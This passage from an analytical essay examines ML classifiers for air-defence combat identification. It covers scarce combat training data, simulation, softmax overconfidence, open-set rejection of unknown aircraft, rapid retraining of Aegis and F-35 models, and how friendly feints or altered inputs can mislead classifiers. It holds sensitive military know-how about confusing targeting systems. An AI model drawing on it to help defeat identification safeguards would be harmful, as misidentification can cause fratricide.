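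NASA ran a more informative test, with aircraft in flight and published counts. The aim was for drones to recognize nearby aircraft so that they could avoid collisions without dodging harmless objects. Radar tracks for training were scarce, but almost every aircraft records its own position and speed. Holbrook, Garrett and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on these flight logs and tested it on radar tracks, as described in *Aerial Object Trajectory Classification by Training on Flight Controller Data*.

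The logs came from 422 flights and covered about 204 hours. Holbrook and colleagues converted them to nine readings per second to match the radar, then computed 13 features from horizontal, vertical and total speed. They left out radar cross-section because flight logs don't contain it. The classifier had to distinguish between light aeroplanes, fixed-wing drones and multirotor drones.

The model got about 99% of the training examples right. It got 79.7% right using the first second of each radar track, and 88.9% using the first four seconds. These percentages correspond to 47 of 59 tracks and 48 of 54, so much of the apparent gain from waiting comes from the smaller number of tracks. Five tracks were probably left out because they were shorter than four seconds.

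The drop from 99% to 79.7% does not measure the effect of the new sensor alone, because the 99% is a score on the training examples, and such scores are usually too high. Some of the gap would probably have appeared even on new flight logs. However, Holbrook and colleagues point out that logs lack the noise and signal loss of a real radar.

The results for each class are more surprising. The last column here is calculated from the published rates.

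| Class | Training data | Correct from the first second of radar track |
|---|---|---|
| Light aeroplane | 1 flight, 1.6 hours | 21 of 21 |
| Fixed-wing drone | 229 flights, 178 hours | 15 of 22 |
| Multirotor drone | 192 flights, 24 hours | 11 of 16 |

The classifier did best on light aeroplanes, although its training data included only one flight of them. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this was because they flew faster than the drones. The classifier had more than a hundred times as much training data for fixed-wing drones, and 152 of those 178 hours came from the same model of drone that flew in the radar test, but it still got about a third of them wrong.

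The amount of data needed for a class therefore depends on how much it resembles the other classes. Friendly and hostile fighters resemble each other far more than a Cessna resembles a small drone. The test shows that a model trained on data from one source can work reasonably well on data from another when the features, in this case speeds, mean the same thing in both. A range profile depends much more on the particular radar than speed does.

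### Why combat data are scarce

An air force can't arrange more combat to get training data, the way a car company can send out more cars to get pictures of pedestrians. Browne, Harp and colleagues, in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), count only two American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters since the late 1990s, one in 1999 and one in 2017. Even complete recordings of both would give a developer only two examples.

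Exercises supply more tracks, but they are expensive, and the "enemy" aircraft usually belong to the host or its allies and fly within safety rules. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists other obstacles. Some military data are classified, so developers may not have access to them. Other data pass through a ship's systems during operations but nobody saves them. The data developers do obtain can be hard to validate, and an opponent who breaks into the system storing them could corrupt them.

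Armed forces also hide their signatures in peacetime. They keep some radar modes and jamming techniques in reserve for war, so that an opponent can't record them and prepare. Stealth aircraft often carry reflectors on routine flights, which make them easier for air traffic control to see and mask their true radar signature. A classifier trained on peacetime recordings would learn the signature with the reflector, but in wartime the aircraft would fly without it.

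Makers of small drones change them faster than anyone can describe them. Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025), who work for a US defence contractor, note in *Simulating the Skies* that threat data in general are plentiful, but details of individual variants are sparse and soon out of date. An opponent can modify a drone within weeks, while US approval of a new threat model for simulations often takes months.

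Someone also has to label the recorded tracks. A crew that shoots down an aircraft may be able to identify it from the wreckage. If the aircraft leaves instead, the crew may never find out what it was, and the track keeps whatever label the system or an operator gave it at the time. A classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce any mistakes in them. Leaving out the uncertain tracks creates a different bias, because the training set then consists mainly of easy cases.

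### Can simulation fill the gap?

A simulator can produce any number of examples with perfect labels, since its operator chooses what flies. Browne and colleagues, four US Air Force officers, doubt that this solves the problem. They consider air combat extremely difficult to model accurately because radar waves, aircraft materials, several sensors and data links all interact. They also argue that synthetic data can contain only the variables the programmers know about, while a real enemy will do things nobody put into the simulation.

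Recent results on the physics are more encouraging. In 2025 Camus and colleagues combined two simulators. One searches a 3D model for shapes known to reflect strongly, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates their echoes from formulas. The other traces rays as they bounce around the model. The two simplify reality in different ways, so the team hoped their errors would partly cancel out.

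In one study, researchers downloaded ordinary 3D models of ten military vehicles from the internet and gave the surfaces generic materials, without adjusting them to fit the real vehicles. During training, their software repeatedly and randomly varied each simulated image's resolution, background and noise, and the position of the vehicle. Classifiers trained only on these images got almost 88% right on real radar images from MSTAR, a standard American collection. Two earlier attempts to train on simulated images alone had reached 65% and 71%.

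The 2026 study used only the ray-tracing simulator and reached 86% accuracy. The simulator produced the study's 21,600 images in less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the image depends on how rough the ground is. When the training images left out this variation, accuracy fell by more than four percentage points.

These results support using simulation to cover conditions that engineers know about and can model. The tests also considerably favoured simulation, because the team knew which ten vehicles would appear and set the simulated sensor to match the real one, and the 2025 study simulated elevations within three degrees of those in the test. The company that builds both simulators employs most of the researchers. Classifiers trained on real MSTAR images have exceeded 98% accuracy, about ten points higher than those trained on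 simulated images, although the real training images show the same vehicles as the test images and share much of their background.

Accuracy can depend heavily on how closely the simulated vehicles match the real ones. Another team had earlier reached almost 95% on a different collection, whose makers had matched the two closely. When Camus and colleagues repeated the test in a slightly harder setting, accuracy dropped to 66%.

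None of this solves the problem of unknown variables, because developers can't simulate a difference that nobody has noticed. Browne and colleagues cite a medical study in which a cancer-detection program's accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when it moved to another hospital, although its developers had kept constant every factor they had thought of. Developers also can't download a model of an enemy's new stealth fighter with the right surface coating and engine blades, as they can download one of an old Soviet tank.

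Grimes and colleagues propose using machine learning to infer the missing characteristics of new threats from simulations and a few real samples. That may work for a known drone with a slightly larger battery. But a program that fills gaps from patterns in known aircraft will tend to make new aircraft look like them, and its errors will be largest for the aircraft that are least like the known ones. Grimes and colleagues argue for the approach without measuring how well it identifies real threats.

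Browne and colleagues' argument is weaker when they generalize about AI as a whole. They write that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but it had carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020 and by spring 2025 reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Those rides were in mapped cities, which supports a narrower version of their argument, that autonomy works better when the operator limits it to conditions the data cover. Pulella and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for radar images and recommend restricting a classifier to particular aircraft types, viewing angles and airports.

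They also claim that the most advanced algorithms "can only regurgitate training data in complex ways", but "regurgitate" is a poor description of what these systems do. In July 2025, the summer their article appeared, an experimental version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since.

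General-purpose models learn from an enormous variety of text, images and problems, which is probably part of the reason they cope with new tasks. A radar classifier trained on a few thousand tracks from one radar lacks that variety and doesn't inherit the ability. The progress of large models undermines the claim that AI can never generalize, but it doesn't reduce the shortage of combat data.

How quickly training data becomes outdated depends on the aircraft. Airliners cruise at much the same speeds as five years ago, and the engines of an Su-27 have the same number of blades. The claim that an AI trained on five-year-old data would be "wholly unprepared" for combat today is far more plausible for small drones.

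Their article is also about autonomous combat aircraft, which would have to understand a whole battle and manoeuvre in it. Recognizing one track is a narrower task, so a classifier could be useful even if they are right about autonomous fighters, and proof that it works would not refute their argument.

### Measuring a training set before trusting it

If nobody can collect a complete training set, a buyer at least needs to know what is missing from the one on offer. Bruce Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, first proposed a set of measurements for this in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (2021). His *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022) develops them in more detail and suggests what the US military should require in its contracts.

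In Nagy's Training Set Alignment Test, experts rank the *attributes*, the pieces of information the classifier receives, by their importance in operations. The developers then rank the same attributes by how often they occur in the training set. The agreement between the two rankings is scored out of 10. Nagy considers a perfect match unrealistic and suggests that 7.5 might be a reasonable expectation. His worked example, with 17 attributes, scores 8.3.

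The test could reveal that experts rank the encrypted IFF reply first while most of the training tracks have no IFF data. But it counts how often an attribute occurs, which is a poor guide to how much its values vary. If every track in a training set includes a speed, speed gets the highest possible score for frequency, even if all the aircraft flew at 250 metres per second.

A further measurement deals with information that goes missing in use. Nagy divides attributes into primary ones, which the classifier mainly relies on, and secondary ones, which it can fall back on. For each class, developers calculate two ratios:

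σ = number of primary attributes / number of all attributes

δ = number of examples with primary attributes / number of all examples

Suppose a classifier for friendly fighters uses 12 attributes, six of them primary, and 9,800 of its 10,000 training examples contain the primary ones. σ is then 0.5 and δ is 0.98. The classifier has only 200 examples from which to learn to recognise a friendly fighter when the primary attributes, its best evidence, are unavailable. Developers plot the two ratios on a grid with green, yellow and red zones. The project team sets these zones in advance according to the conditions it expects. In the yellow zone, developers must justify the training set further. In the red zone, they must also explain how someone will supervise the system when something unexpected happens.

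Nagy also distinguishes *missing* data, lost to a fault, from *sparse* data, where the equipment works but has nothing to report. In combat identification, a broken IFF interrogator produces missing data, while a working one that gets no reply produces sparse data, which is weak evidence about the aircraft. If the training set records both as "no reply", the classifier can't learn the difference and will treat a fault in the battery's own equipment as evidence against every aircraft in range.

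The contract would specify how often each kind of gap should occur in training and what success rate the classifier must reach with and without its primary attributes. It would also require roughly equal numbers of examples for each class, unlike the NASA logs, which contain only one light-aeroplane flight.

Nagy developed these measurements on a simulation of robots delivering packages, and he doesn't show that a higher score leads to better accuracy in use. The measurements also depend on what the experts expect the classifier to face. Nagy accepts this limit, writing that no training set prepares a model for surprises and that warfare will always contain them.

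He advises that someone other than the developers set aside test data before the developers see any of it. If real data are scarce, he suggests keeping possibly all of them for the test and training on simulated data. The developers lose their best training examples, but the buyer finds out how the classifier performs on real data. For aircraft, the satellite experiment suggests going further and holding back every track from at least one radar, one location and one season, because a test on a random sample of the same recordings would have missed the failures that Pulella and colleagues found.

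## Unfamiliar aircraft and misplaced confidence

An ordinary classifier can only choose among its *known* types, the ones its developers labelled. If it was trained on airliners, fighters and cruise missiles, it will assign a friendly air force's new jet-powered drone to one of the three, possibly with high confidence. A new radar or an odd viewing angle makes an aircraft harder to recognize, but if the type is known, the classifier can still give the right answer.

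### How a poor match becomes a confident answer

Most neural-network classifiers compute one score for each known type, then convert the scores into percentages with a formula called *softmax*:

percentage for a type = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all known types

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the new drone gets these invented scores.

| Known type | Score | e^score | Softmax output |
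|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 5 | 148.4 | 93.6% |
| Fighter | 2 | 7.4 | 4.7% |
| Airliner | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7% |

The classifier has no "none of these" category, and its outputs always add up to 100%. It therefore labels the drone a cruise missile with 94% confidence.

That figure depends only on how far the missile's score exceeds the other two. If all three scores were ten points lower, at −5, −8 and −9, the percentages would be the same, even though the drone would match every type far less well. Doubling the original scores to 10, 4 and 2 raises the missile's share to 99.7%.

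Developers have often tried to catch unknown objects by rejecting any identification with a confidence score below a set threshold. This assumes that unknown objects get low scores, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). The drone would pass a threshold of 90%. A network's outputs for targets it was trained on can look indistinguishable from its outputs for other targets, according to *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025), a study partly from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

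A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence are right. Developers measure calibration on a test set, and the result holds only for a similar mix of aircraft. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 verdicts at 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time on known types. If 200 of the aircraft belong to types missing from its training data, it gets all 200 wrong and 720 of the other 800 right. Its accuracy is 72%, but the display still shows 90%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was far larger in the Air Force test with a changed sensor.

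A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number before applying softmax. Dividing by two brings the drone's 94% down to 74%. It also lowers the percentage for a real cruise missile, so the crew still can't tell which of the two objects is unfamiliar.

### Why "unknown" does not mean "hostile"

*Open-set recognition* is classification that can also label an aircraft as none of the types in the training set. This label doesn't indicate who operates the aircraft. A friendly air force's new drone is an unknown type until developers add it to the set, while an enemy Su-27 may be one of the best-represented types.

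*Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition*, the 2024 study that called high accuracies on noisy aircraft images a false promise, wrongly equates "known" with friend and "novel" with foe in its summary of contributions. An air-defence battery that followed this rule would declare an unfamiliar friendly drone hostile and a familiar enemy Su-27 friendly.

Air-defence crews also use "unknown" for a track whose identity nobody has established. An aircraft of unknown type can still be clearly friendly if it has given a valid encrypted IFF reply. Software that copied the classifier's "unknown" into the identity field would discard that evidence. The mistake could be fatal under "weapons free", which permits crews to fire at unknowns.

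### Rejecting an aircraft by its distance from known types

Softmax compares the known types with each other. To detect an unfamiliar aircraft, a program also needs to measure how well the best match fits, and many methods use distance for this.

A neural network first converts each image or radar signature into a list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. Training arranges the points so that examples of the same type lie close together. The 2024 study did this with three images at a time: an *anchor*, a second image of the same type and an image of a different type. The training procedure reduces this quantity:

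loss = max(distance to same type − distance to different type + margin, 0)

Suppose the anchor is a picture of a B-52 bomber, another B-52 is 0.8 away, a transport is 1.5 away and the margin is 1. The loss is 0.8 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.3, so training adjusts the network to bring the two B-52s closer together or move the transport further from the anchor. Once the transport is at least 1 further away than the second B-52, the loss is zero and these three pictures cause no further adjustment.

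When a new aircraft appears, the program measures its distance from each known group and rejects the aircraft as unknown if even the nearest group lies beyond a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the friendly drone's point lies 7 from the cruise missiles, 10 from the fighters and 11 from the airliners. A softmax that uses the negative distances as scores would again give "cruise missile, 93.6%", because the gaps between the distances are the same as before. But the program rejects the drone, because 7 is more than twice the threshold.

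The threshold can be based on how widely the known examples scatter. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which deals with radio signals from drones, sets it at the average distance within each group plus three standard deviations. If the average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, the threshold is 3. The program keeps the rejected signals and searches them for clusters that may represent a new type of drone.

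The threshold works on a new sensor only if that sensor puts the points in roughly the same places. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on recognizing individual radio transmitters, warns that distance thresholds may become unreliable on a different receiver because its hardware shifts the features. An air defence battery with a new radar might therefore reject familiar aircraft or accept unfamiliar ones until someone resets the thresholds.

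Errors are harder to fix when an unknown object looks much like a known type. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes how a measure of uncertainty can fail in this case because the groups overlap. If a new friendly drone and an enemy missile produce the same data points, no threshold will separate them, and the crew needs a finer measurement or a different kind of evidence.

### A 2024 test on satellite images

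*Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* applied this method to combat identification using MTARSI, a public collection of satellite images of aircraft. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used older image networks and relied on overhead images, which a missile battery would rarely have, but its account of the errors in MTARSI is still useful.

The first version of MTARSI had 9,385 images of 20 aircraft types. Researchers found as many as ten types filed under a single airliner label. Some images labelled F-15 showed other fighters, and some labelled F-16 didn't show an F-16. Identical pictures appeared in both the training and test sets, sometimes under different type names.

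On one version of the collection, the team's ordinary classifiers reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0. F1 combines the share of a type's aircraft that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that type. On a less noisy version, the score dropped to 0.84. Twelve specialists, including pilots and satellite image analysts, then corrected the labels, while a program searched for duplicates. They merged the B-29 bomber and the P-3 patrol aircraft into one class because the images under the two names were nearly identical, so a classifier trained on the cleaned collection can't learn to tell them apart.

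For each test image, the program averaged the distances to the five nearest stored images. If the average reached a threshold, it labelled the aircraft novel. Otherwise, it chose the most common type among the five. The researchers set the threshold using 27 types, five of which they treated as novel. They then tested the method on 16 more types that the network had not seen in training. They stored a few example images of 13 of these, which made them "known" without retraining, and treated the other three as novel.

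| Network | F1, known or novel | F1, aircraft type |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 0.936 | 0.861 |
| ResNet | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| SwinV2 | 0.83 | 0.705 |
| EfficientNet | 0.827 | 0.722 |

ConvNext's F1 for the novel types alone was only about 0.72. A program would get that score if, for example, it found 72% of the novel aircraft and was right 72% of the time when it labelled an aircraft novel. The 0.936 must therefore be an average that mostly reflects known aircraft.

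SwinV2 separated known from novel types well on the 27 types used to set the threshold, but its distances shifted on the new ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't set a threshold without a development set containing some novel types. Three novel types are also very few, and a different three could have produced quite different scores.

### Recent results on radar signatures

More recent studies have tested open-set recognition on radar data. In *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the range profiles of 15 flying objects. They used eight to teach a network general features and seven for testing: the F-16, the B-52, a tanker, an early-warning aircraft, an electronic warfare aircraft, a cruise missile and a towed decoy. In each trial, five of the seven were known and two were unknown, and the network received only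 five or ten examples of each known type.

The program surrounds each known type with a sphere in the space of points, setting the radius from the distances of that type's examples. It rejects a new object that lies too far outside every sphere. The table includes a common measure called AUROC, which is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen unknown object as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one, where guessing gives 50%.

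| Unknown objects | Examples per known type | Accuracy on known types | AUROC | Unknowns accepted as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary pair | 5 | 95.0% | 91.3% | 28.0% |
| An arbitrary pair | 10 | 96.6% | 93.1% | 22.9% |
| Missile and decoy | 5 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 19.2% |
| Missile and decoy | 10 | 94.5% | 95.6% | 6.8% |

The last column assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of the known objects. For an arbitrary pair, about a quarter of the unknown objects still get a known label, even though the AUROC is above 90%. The best of the four earlier methods that Xu and colleagues tested accepted nearly half of the unknown objects.

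They expected the missile and the decoy to be the harder pair. The simulated radar divides the echo into slices three metres deep, so from some angles a small missile and an F-16 look much alike. But their own program did better on this pair, which suggests that the error rate depends heavily on which objects are unknown.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, added jamming to simulated range profiles of 12 aircraft types and kept three types out of training. Their program accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft, with an AUROC of 90.5%, but they don't report how many unknown aircraft it rejected at that setting. For a given set of distances, loosening the threshold to accept 99.75% of known aircraft instead of 95% can only let more unknown ones through, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show that the program rejects unknown aircraft well.

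Flynn and colleagues trained 25 networks to identify ground vehicles in radar images, using simulated images plus 250 real ones, and averaged the networks' outputs. Together, the networks identified 92% of the known vehicles correctly. When the program also had to reject unknown vehicles, overall accuracy fell to 74%. Most of the extra errors were unknown vehicles that the program assigned to two of the known types. Without the 250 real images, the 25 networks together did worse than a single one, both at identifying known vehicles and at separating them from unknown ones.

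Developers can also train a program on stand-ins for unknown objects. Flynn and colleagues used three real vehicles labelled only as "unknown", while *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) uses artificially generated classes. Xu and colleagues object that such training works only as far as the stand-ins resemble the real unknowns, and their comparison supports this. One method that relies on stand-ins had an AUROC of 92% with the missile and decoy as unknowns, but only 63% with an arbitrary pair. Developers who could list everything likely to appear over a battlefield would not need stand-ins, because they could train the program on those objects directly.

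### What abstaining costs the crew

Rejecting an aircraft as unknown avoids a false label but leaves the crew to identify it. Suppose a battery tracks 200 aircraft, 190 of known types and ten of unknown types. At the error rates Xu and colleagues found for ten examples and an arbitrary pair, the program would reject about ten of the known aircraft and eight of the unknown ones, and would give the other two unknown aircraft false labels.

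The crew would then have about 17 unresolved contacts, more than half of them familiar aircraft that the program rejected by mistake. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each contact's IFF replies and flight plan, checking all of them would take more than eight minutes. A missile that flies at 250 metres per second and first appears 20 kilometres away arrives in 80 seconds, which is enough time for two checks.

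The threshold controls this trade-off. The 2024 study and Flynn and colleagues both set it to maximize the share of unknown objects rejected minus the share of known objects rejected, which gives a one-point change in either share equal weight. A commander may give more weight to mistaken rejections, because known aircraft are far more numerous and each mistaken rejection takes up time. But if a false "cruise missile" label could lead to a launch, preventing one such label may be worth many extra checks.

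Developers can make an abstention more useful by having the program report how the object failed to match. For the friendly drone, "no match, nearest type cruise missile, more than twice the permitted distance" gives an operator more information than "unknown". But an operator in a hurry might read only "cruise missile", especially one used to relying on the system. A program can also give a partial answer, as Bhutia and colleagues' classifier does with "bomber or airliner", but this helps only if the true type is one of the two.

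Abstentions are also likely to come in clusters. A raid with a new type of drone could fill the list with unknown contacts just when the crew has least time to check them.

### Retraining between missions

The obvious way to handle unfamiliar aircraft is to add each new type to the training set quickly. Lockheed Martin, which makes both the Aegis combat system and the F-35 fighter, says it can now do this far faster than before.

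Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes the process for Aegis. The Navy downloads data from a mission, and specialists at the company's AI centre analyse them and update the "weights" files, which contain the internal numbers that training adjusts. The main software stays the same, so the Navy doesn't need a full software upgrade. The company says that work that once took weeks or months now takes days or even hours, and that the updates help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks. It gives no figures for accuracy or false alarms before and after an update.

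The company also says the unchanged software is already certified and that it has automated the testing. But a classifier's output depends on its weights, so certifying the rest of the software doesn't show that new weights are safe. The value of the process depends on what the automated tests check, which the company doesn't describe.

The F-35 trial involved identifying radar transmitters, such as those of enemy air-defence batteries, rather than aircraft types. As Trevithick reported in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (2026), Lockheed Martin flew a trained model that showed its own identification on the pilot's display alongside the existing system's. Engineers then labelled new transmitters with an automated tool, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight.

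The company's announcement gives only that retraining time and no accuracy figures for either system. Trevithick points out that outsiders do not know how long the engineers took to get the data from the aircraft and send back the new model. The trial supports the claim that retraining itself can be quick, but it does not show that the retrained model was more accurate or that the whole process took minutes.

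Retraining also depends on labelling new signals correctly. During patrols near Ukraine in 2022, an F-35 failed to identify a Russian SA-20 air-defence system, possibly because the system's radar was using a mode reserved for war. The aircraft flagged the signal, specialists updated the aircraft's data, and NATO aircraft could then identify the system. The specialists could label the signal because intelligence reports had already placed an SA-20 there. There may be no such report for an unfamiliar aircraft that crosses a radar screen and leaves. If someone wrongly labels a friendly drone as hostile, fast retraining will spread the mistake, and even a correct update comes too late for the first encounter.

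An update can also make the classifier worse at recognizing aircraft it already knows. Training on new examples changes the weights the classifier also uses for older types, so accuracy on those types can collapse, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Smaller losses matter too. If an update adds a new drone but lowers accuracy on airliners from 99% to 97%, the number of errors over 5,000 airliner tracks rises from 50 to 150.

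A small test could easily miss this. With 100 airliner tracks, the expected number of errors rises only from one to three, and the damaged classifier would make two or fewer errors in about 42% of such tests. With 10,000 tracks, the expected number rises from 100 to 300, which would be unmistakable. Computing time is not an obstacle, because Xu and colleagues' program takes 2.2 milliseconds per range profile on a small chip and so could classify 10,000 profiles in 22 seconds. It is harder to collect that many correctly labelled recordings of every type the battery must not misidentify.

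In a US Navy study, *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) proposed safeguards for this kind of updating. Their system keeps a reserve set of weights while it trains another. It replaces the reserve set only if the new weights meet safety standards and the old ones fail them or perform worse. A person must also approve the change, unless the operator has turned off that requirement. The system uses a fixed test set to check for forgetting.

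The system was tested only on images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated. Retraining kept accuracy up when the images changed slowly but made little difference when they changed quickly. The introduction of a new weapon mid-campaign may well be closer to the quick change.

Lockheed Martin says it and the Navy want to move the data processing onto the ship so that Aegis can update itself in almost real time. That would leave less time for people to check the labels. Goodman and colleagues' system adds examples to its training data when it is confident of their labels. The friendly drone labeled a "cruise missile" with 94% confidence could therefore become a training example for cruise missiles, unless the software first recognizes it as unknown.

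Current methods don't reliably prevent this. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested four methods that let a classifier update itself on new data. The test images were distorted photographs, some of them from unknown classes. The methods had difficulty both classifying known classes accurately and detecting unknown ones, and they only partly excluded the unknown images from their updates. Lockheed Martin hasn't said how an onboard system would label its data, so these results may not apply to Aegis. Keeping new weights in reserve until people had checked the labels would avoid the problem but lose some of the speed.

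## How a friendly manoeuvre can look like an attack

A classifier can identify an aircraft's type correctly and still declare a friendly crew hostile because the crew is flying the way attackers usually fly. A flight's *profile* is its height, speed and heading, and how these change over time. If friendly crews and attackers fly the same profile, a classifier trained only on profiles cannot tell them apart, and the defenders need other evidence of who is flying.

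### Four kinds of misleading behaviour

In a *deceptive friendly flight*, a crew deliberately misleads the enemy about what its aircraft is or what it is about to do. In January 1967, American F-4 fighters over North Vietnam flew the routes and used the call signs of F-105 bombers. MiG-21s came up to intercept the supposed bombers, and the American pilots claimed to have shot down seven of them.

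In an *innocent resemblance*, such as the damaged jet heading straight for its runway, nobody intends to mislead anyone. Another example may have occurred in Denmark on 28 September 2025, when soldiers at the Borris firing range shot at what they, rather than a classifier, believed was a drone. Flight-tracking data showed an airliner 2,800 metres up at the time of the shots. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP, the Danish military first said that the soldiers had fired about ten minutes after the airliner passed, at an object no more than 200 metres up. In a revised report, it accepted that they had fired earlier, possibly while the airliner was passing.

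*False signals* misrepresent what or where an aircraft is. C4 Defence's *Chinese Drone Imitates British Typhoon Fighter Jet* (2025) describes a military drone near China's Hainan Island that broadcast the identity of a Royal Air Force Typhoon. Its movements revealed the deception because it did not fly like a fast combat aircraft. Other false signals come from decoys that reflect radar like a larger aircraft and transmitters that create echoes where nothing is flying.

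*Altered inputs* are images or tracks with small changes chosen to exploit the weaknesses of a particular kind of model. The changes make the model give a wrong answer, even if a person would notice nothing odd. In 2020 FlightGlobal reported an example from Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, in which a leading image classifier labelled a clearly recognisable airliner as a pig.

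| | What the sensors record | Whom it is meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive friendly flight | the aircraft's real movements | the enemy |
| Innocent resemblance | the aircraft's real movements | nobody |
| False signals | a false identity, position or echo | anyone who receives them |
| Altered inputs | data changed to exploit a model | the model's users |

A second sensor can often show that a signal is false, as in the Typhoon case. It helps much less with a deceptive or innocent flight, because the first sensor had already measured the aircraft's movement correctly.

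Altered inputs may be the least practical of these methods in war, though they have attracted a lot of academic research. An attacker needs to know a lot about the model and then get the altered data in front of its sensors. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organization RAND, concludes that older methods of deception are more practical and effective.

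### Why friendly crews do this, and why their own side may not know

A feint can draw enemy fighters away from the real attack, or make the enemy use up missiles and switch on radars it would rather keep hidden. Ground forces do the same. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes how drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines before a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. The loudspeakers played recorded Ukrainian voices where there were no Ukrainian soldiers. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Deceiving the Enemy* proposes using drones to deceive people who aim weapons by eye, because a drone can do this without endangering a pilot.

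Crews also stay silent to avoid detection. A radio call, a radar pulse or a transponder reply can reveal an aircraft's position to anyone with a suitable receiver, so a crew may switch off the equipment that would identify it to its own side.

A feint aimed at the enemy can also seem threatening to a friendly battery. On the way home, the crew flies towards its own defences, perhaps still silent and outside the usual corridors. Near a front line or in a narrow sea, both sides' radars may also watch the same airspace, and a mock attack on an enemy ship can pass close to a friendly one.

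The planners could warn every battery beforehand, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The enemy might intercept the warning, or notice that the batteries have stopped reacting to aircraft they would normally treat as threats. In a coalition, the battery may belong to a country that isn't cleared to see the plan. Sometimes a battery isn't warned because the route changed late or a data link isn't working.

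### How a profile becomes a sign of an attacker

A classifier can learn to tell its training examples apart by an incidental feature, as the networks tested on satellite images may have done with parking spots. In 2022 the U.S. Naval Institute gave the similar example of a model that recognizes warships by their grey hulls.

A classifier can learn to treat a flight profile as a sign of attack. Suppose developers train it on simulated or recorded attacks and on friendly peacetime flights. Many of the attackers approach fast, without transmitting and away from the air corridors, while the friendly aircraft are mostly on routine trips with their transponders on. Training raises the hostile score for the attackers' profile because this reduces errors on the training set. Only examples of friendly aircraft flying the same profile would lower the score, and the training set contains hardly any.

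A model trained on very few examples can treat an irrelevant feature as a sign of attack. Xia, Chen and Fang (2023), in *Air Combat Intention Recognition with Incomplete Information*, built a decision tree from 24 simulated examples of enemy fighters. In their demonstration, the tree checked the fighter's distance, speed and heading, and then used its compass bearing to decide that it was attacking. Bearing can matter if the enemy's bases all lie in one direction, but with 24 examples divided among 14 final branches, its link to attacks could just as easily be a coincidence.

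Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that training data can build a misclassification into a model, and that the error can spread across a network before anyone can intervene. It cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery mistook for a missile in 2003.

### Working out the odds

Suppose a certain profile occurs in 60% of attacks and in 0.1% of friendly training flights, and that there is one hostile aircraft for every 500 friendly ones. These figures are invented. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the profile points to an attacker. Here it is 600. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that an aircraft with this profile is hostile:

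odds after seeing the profile = odds before × likelihood ratio

= 1/500 × 600 = 1.2

Odds of 1.2 to 1 equal a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or 55%. Counting aircraft gives the same result. Among 500,000 friendly aircraft and 1,000 attackers, 500 friendly aircraft and 600 attackers fly the profile, so 600 of the 1,100 aircraft flying it, or 55%, are attackers.

The friendly force now begins a deception campaign, and 3% of its flights use the profile. The likelihood ratio falls to 60 / 3 = 20 and the odds to 20/500 = 0.04, so the correct probability that an aircraft flying the profile is an attacker is about 4%. There are still 600 attackers with this profile, but 15,000 friendly aircraft now fly it too.

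The classifier still outputs 55% because nobody has retrained it. If it labels everything above 50% as hostile, the number of false hostiles rises from 500 to 15,000. Its original test would not have revealed the problem, because it used peacetime tracks, for which 55% was correct.

The 0.1% may be a poor estimate because combat data are scarce. If developers find ten flights with the profile among 10,000 friendly flights in the training set, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the true rate. The probability that the aircraft is hostile could then be anywhere from 39% to 71%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a training set with only 1,000 friendly flights has a 37% chance of containing no friendly example of the profile.

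More peacetime flights would narrow that range and could make the developers very sure of the 0.1% figure, but it would still be wrong once the deception campaign began.

### Adding friendly feints to the training data

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on friendly feints. Bruce Draper, who ran a DARPA research programme on attempts to deceive AI, described the general method to FlightGlobal, in which developers include the attack they expect in the training.

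Suppose they do this with perfect data, so that the training set has the same mix as the new traffic. The classifier now gives every aircraft with this profile a 4% chance of being hostile, so it stops declaring any of them hostile, including real attackers.

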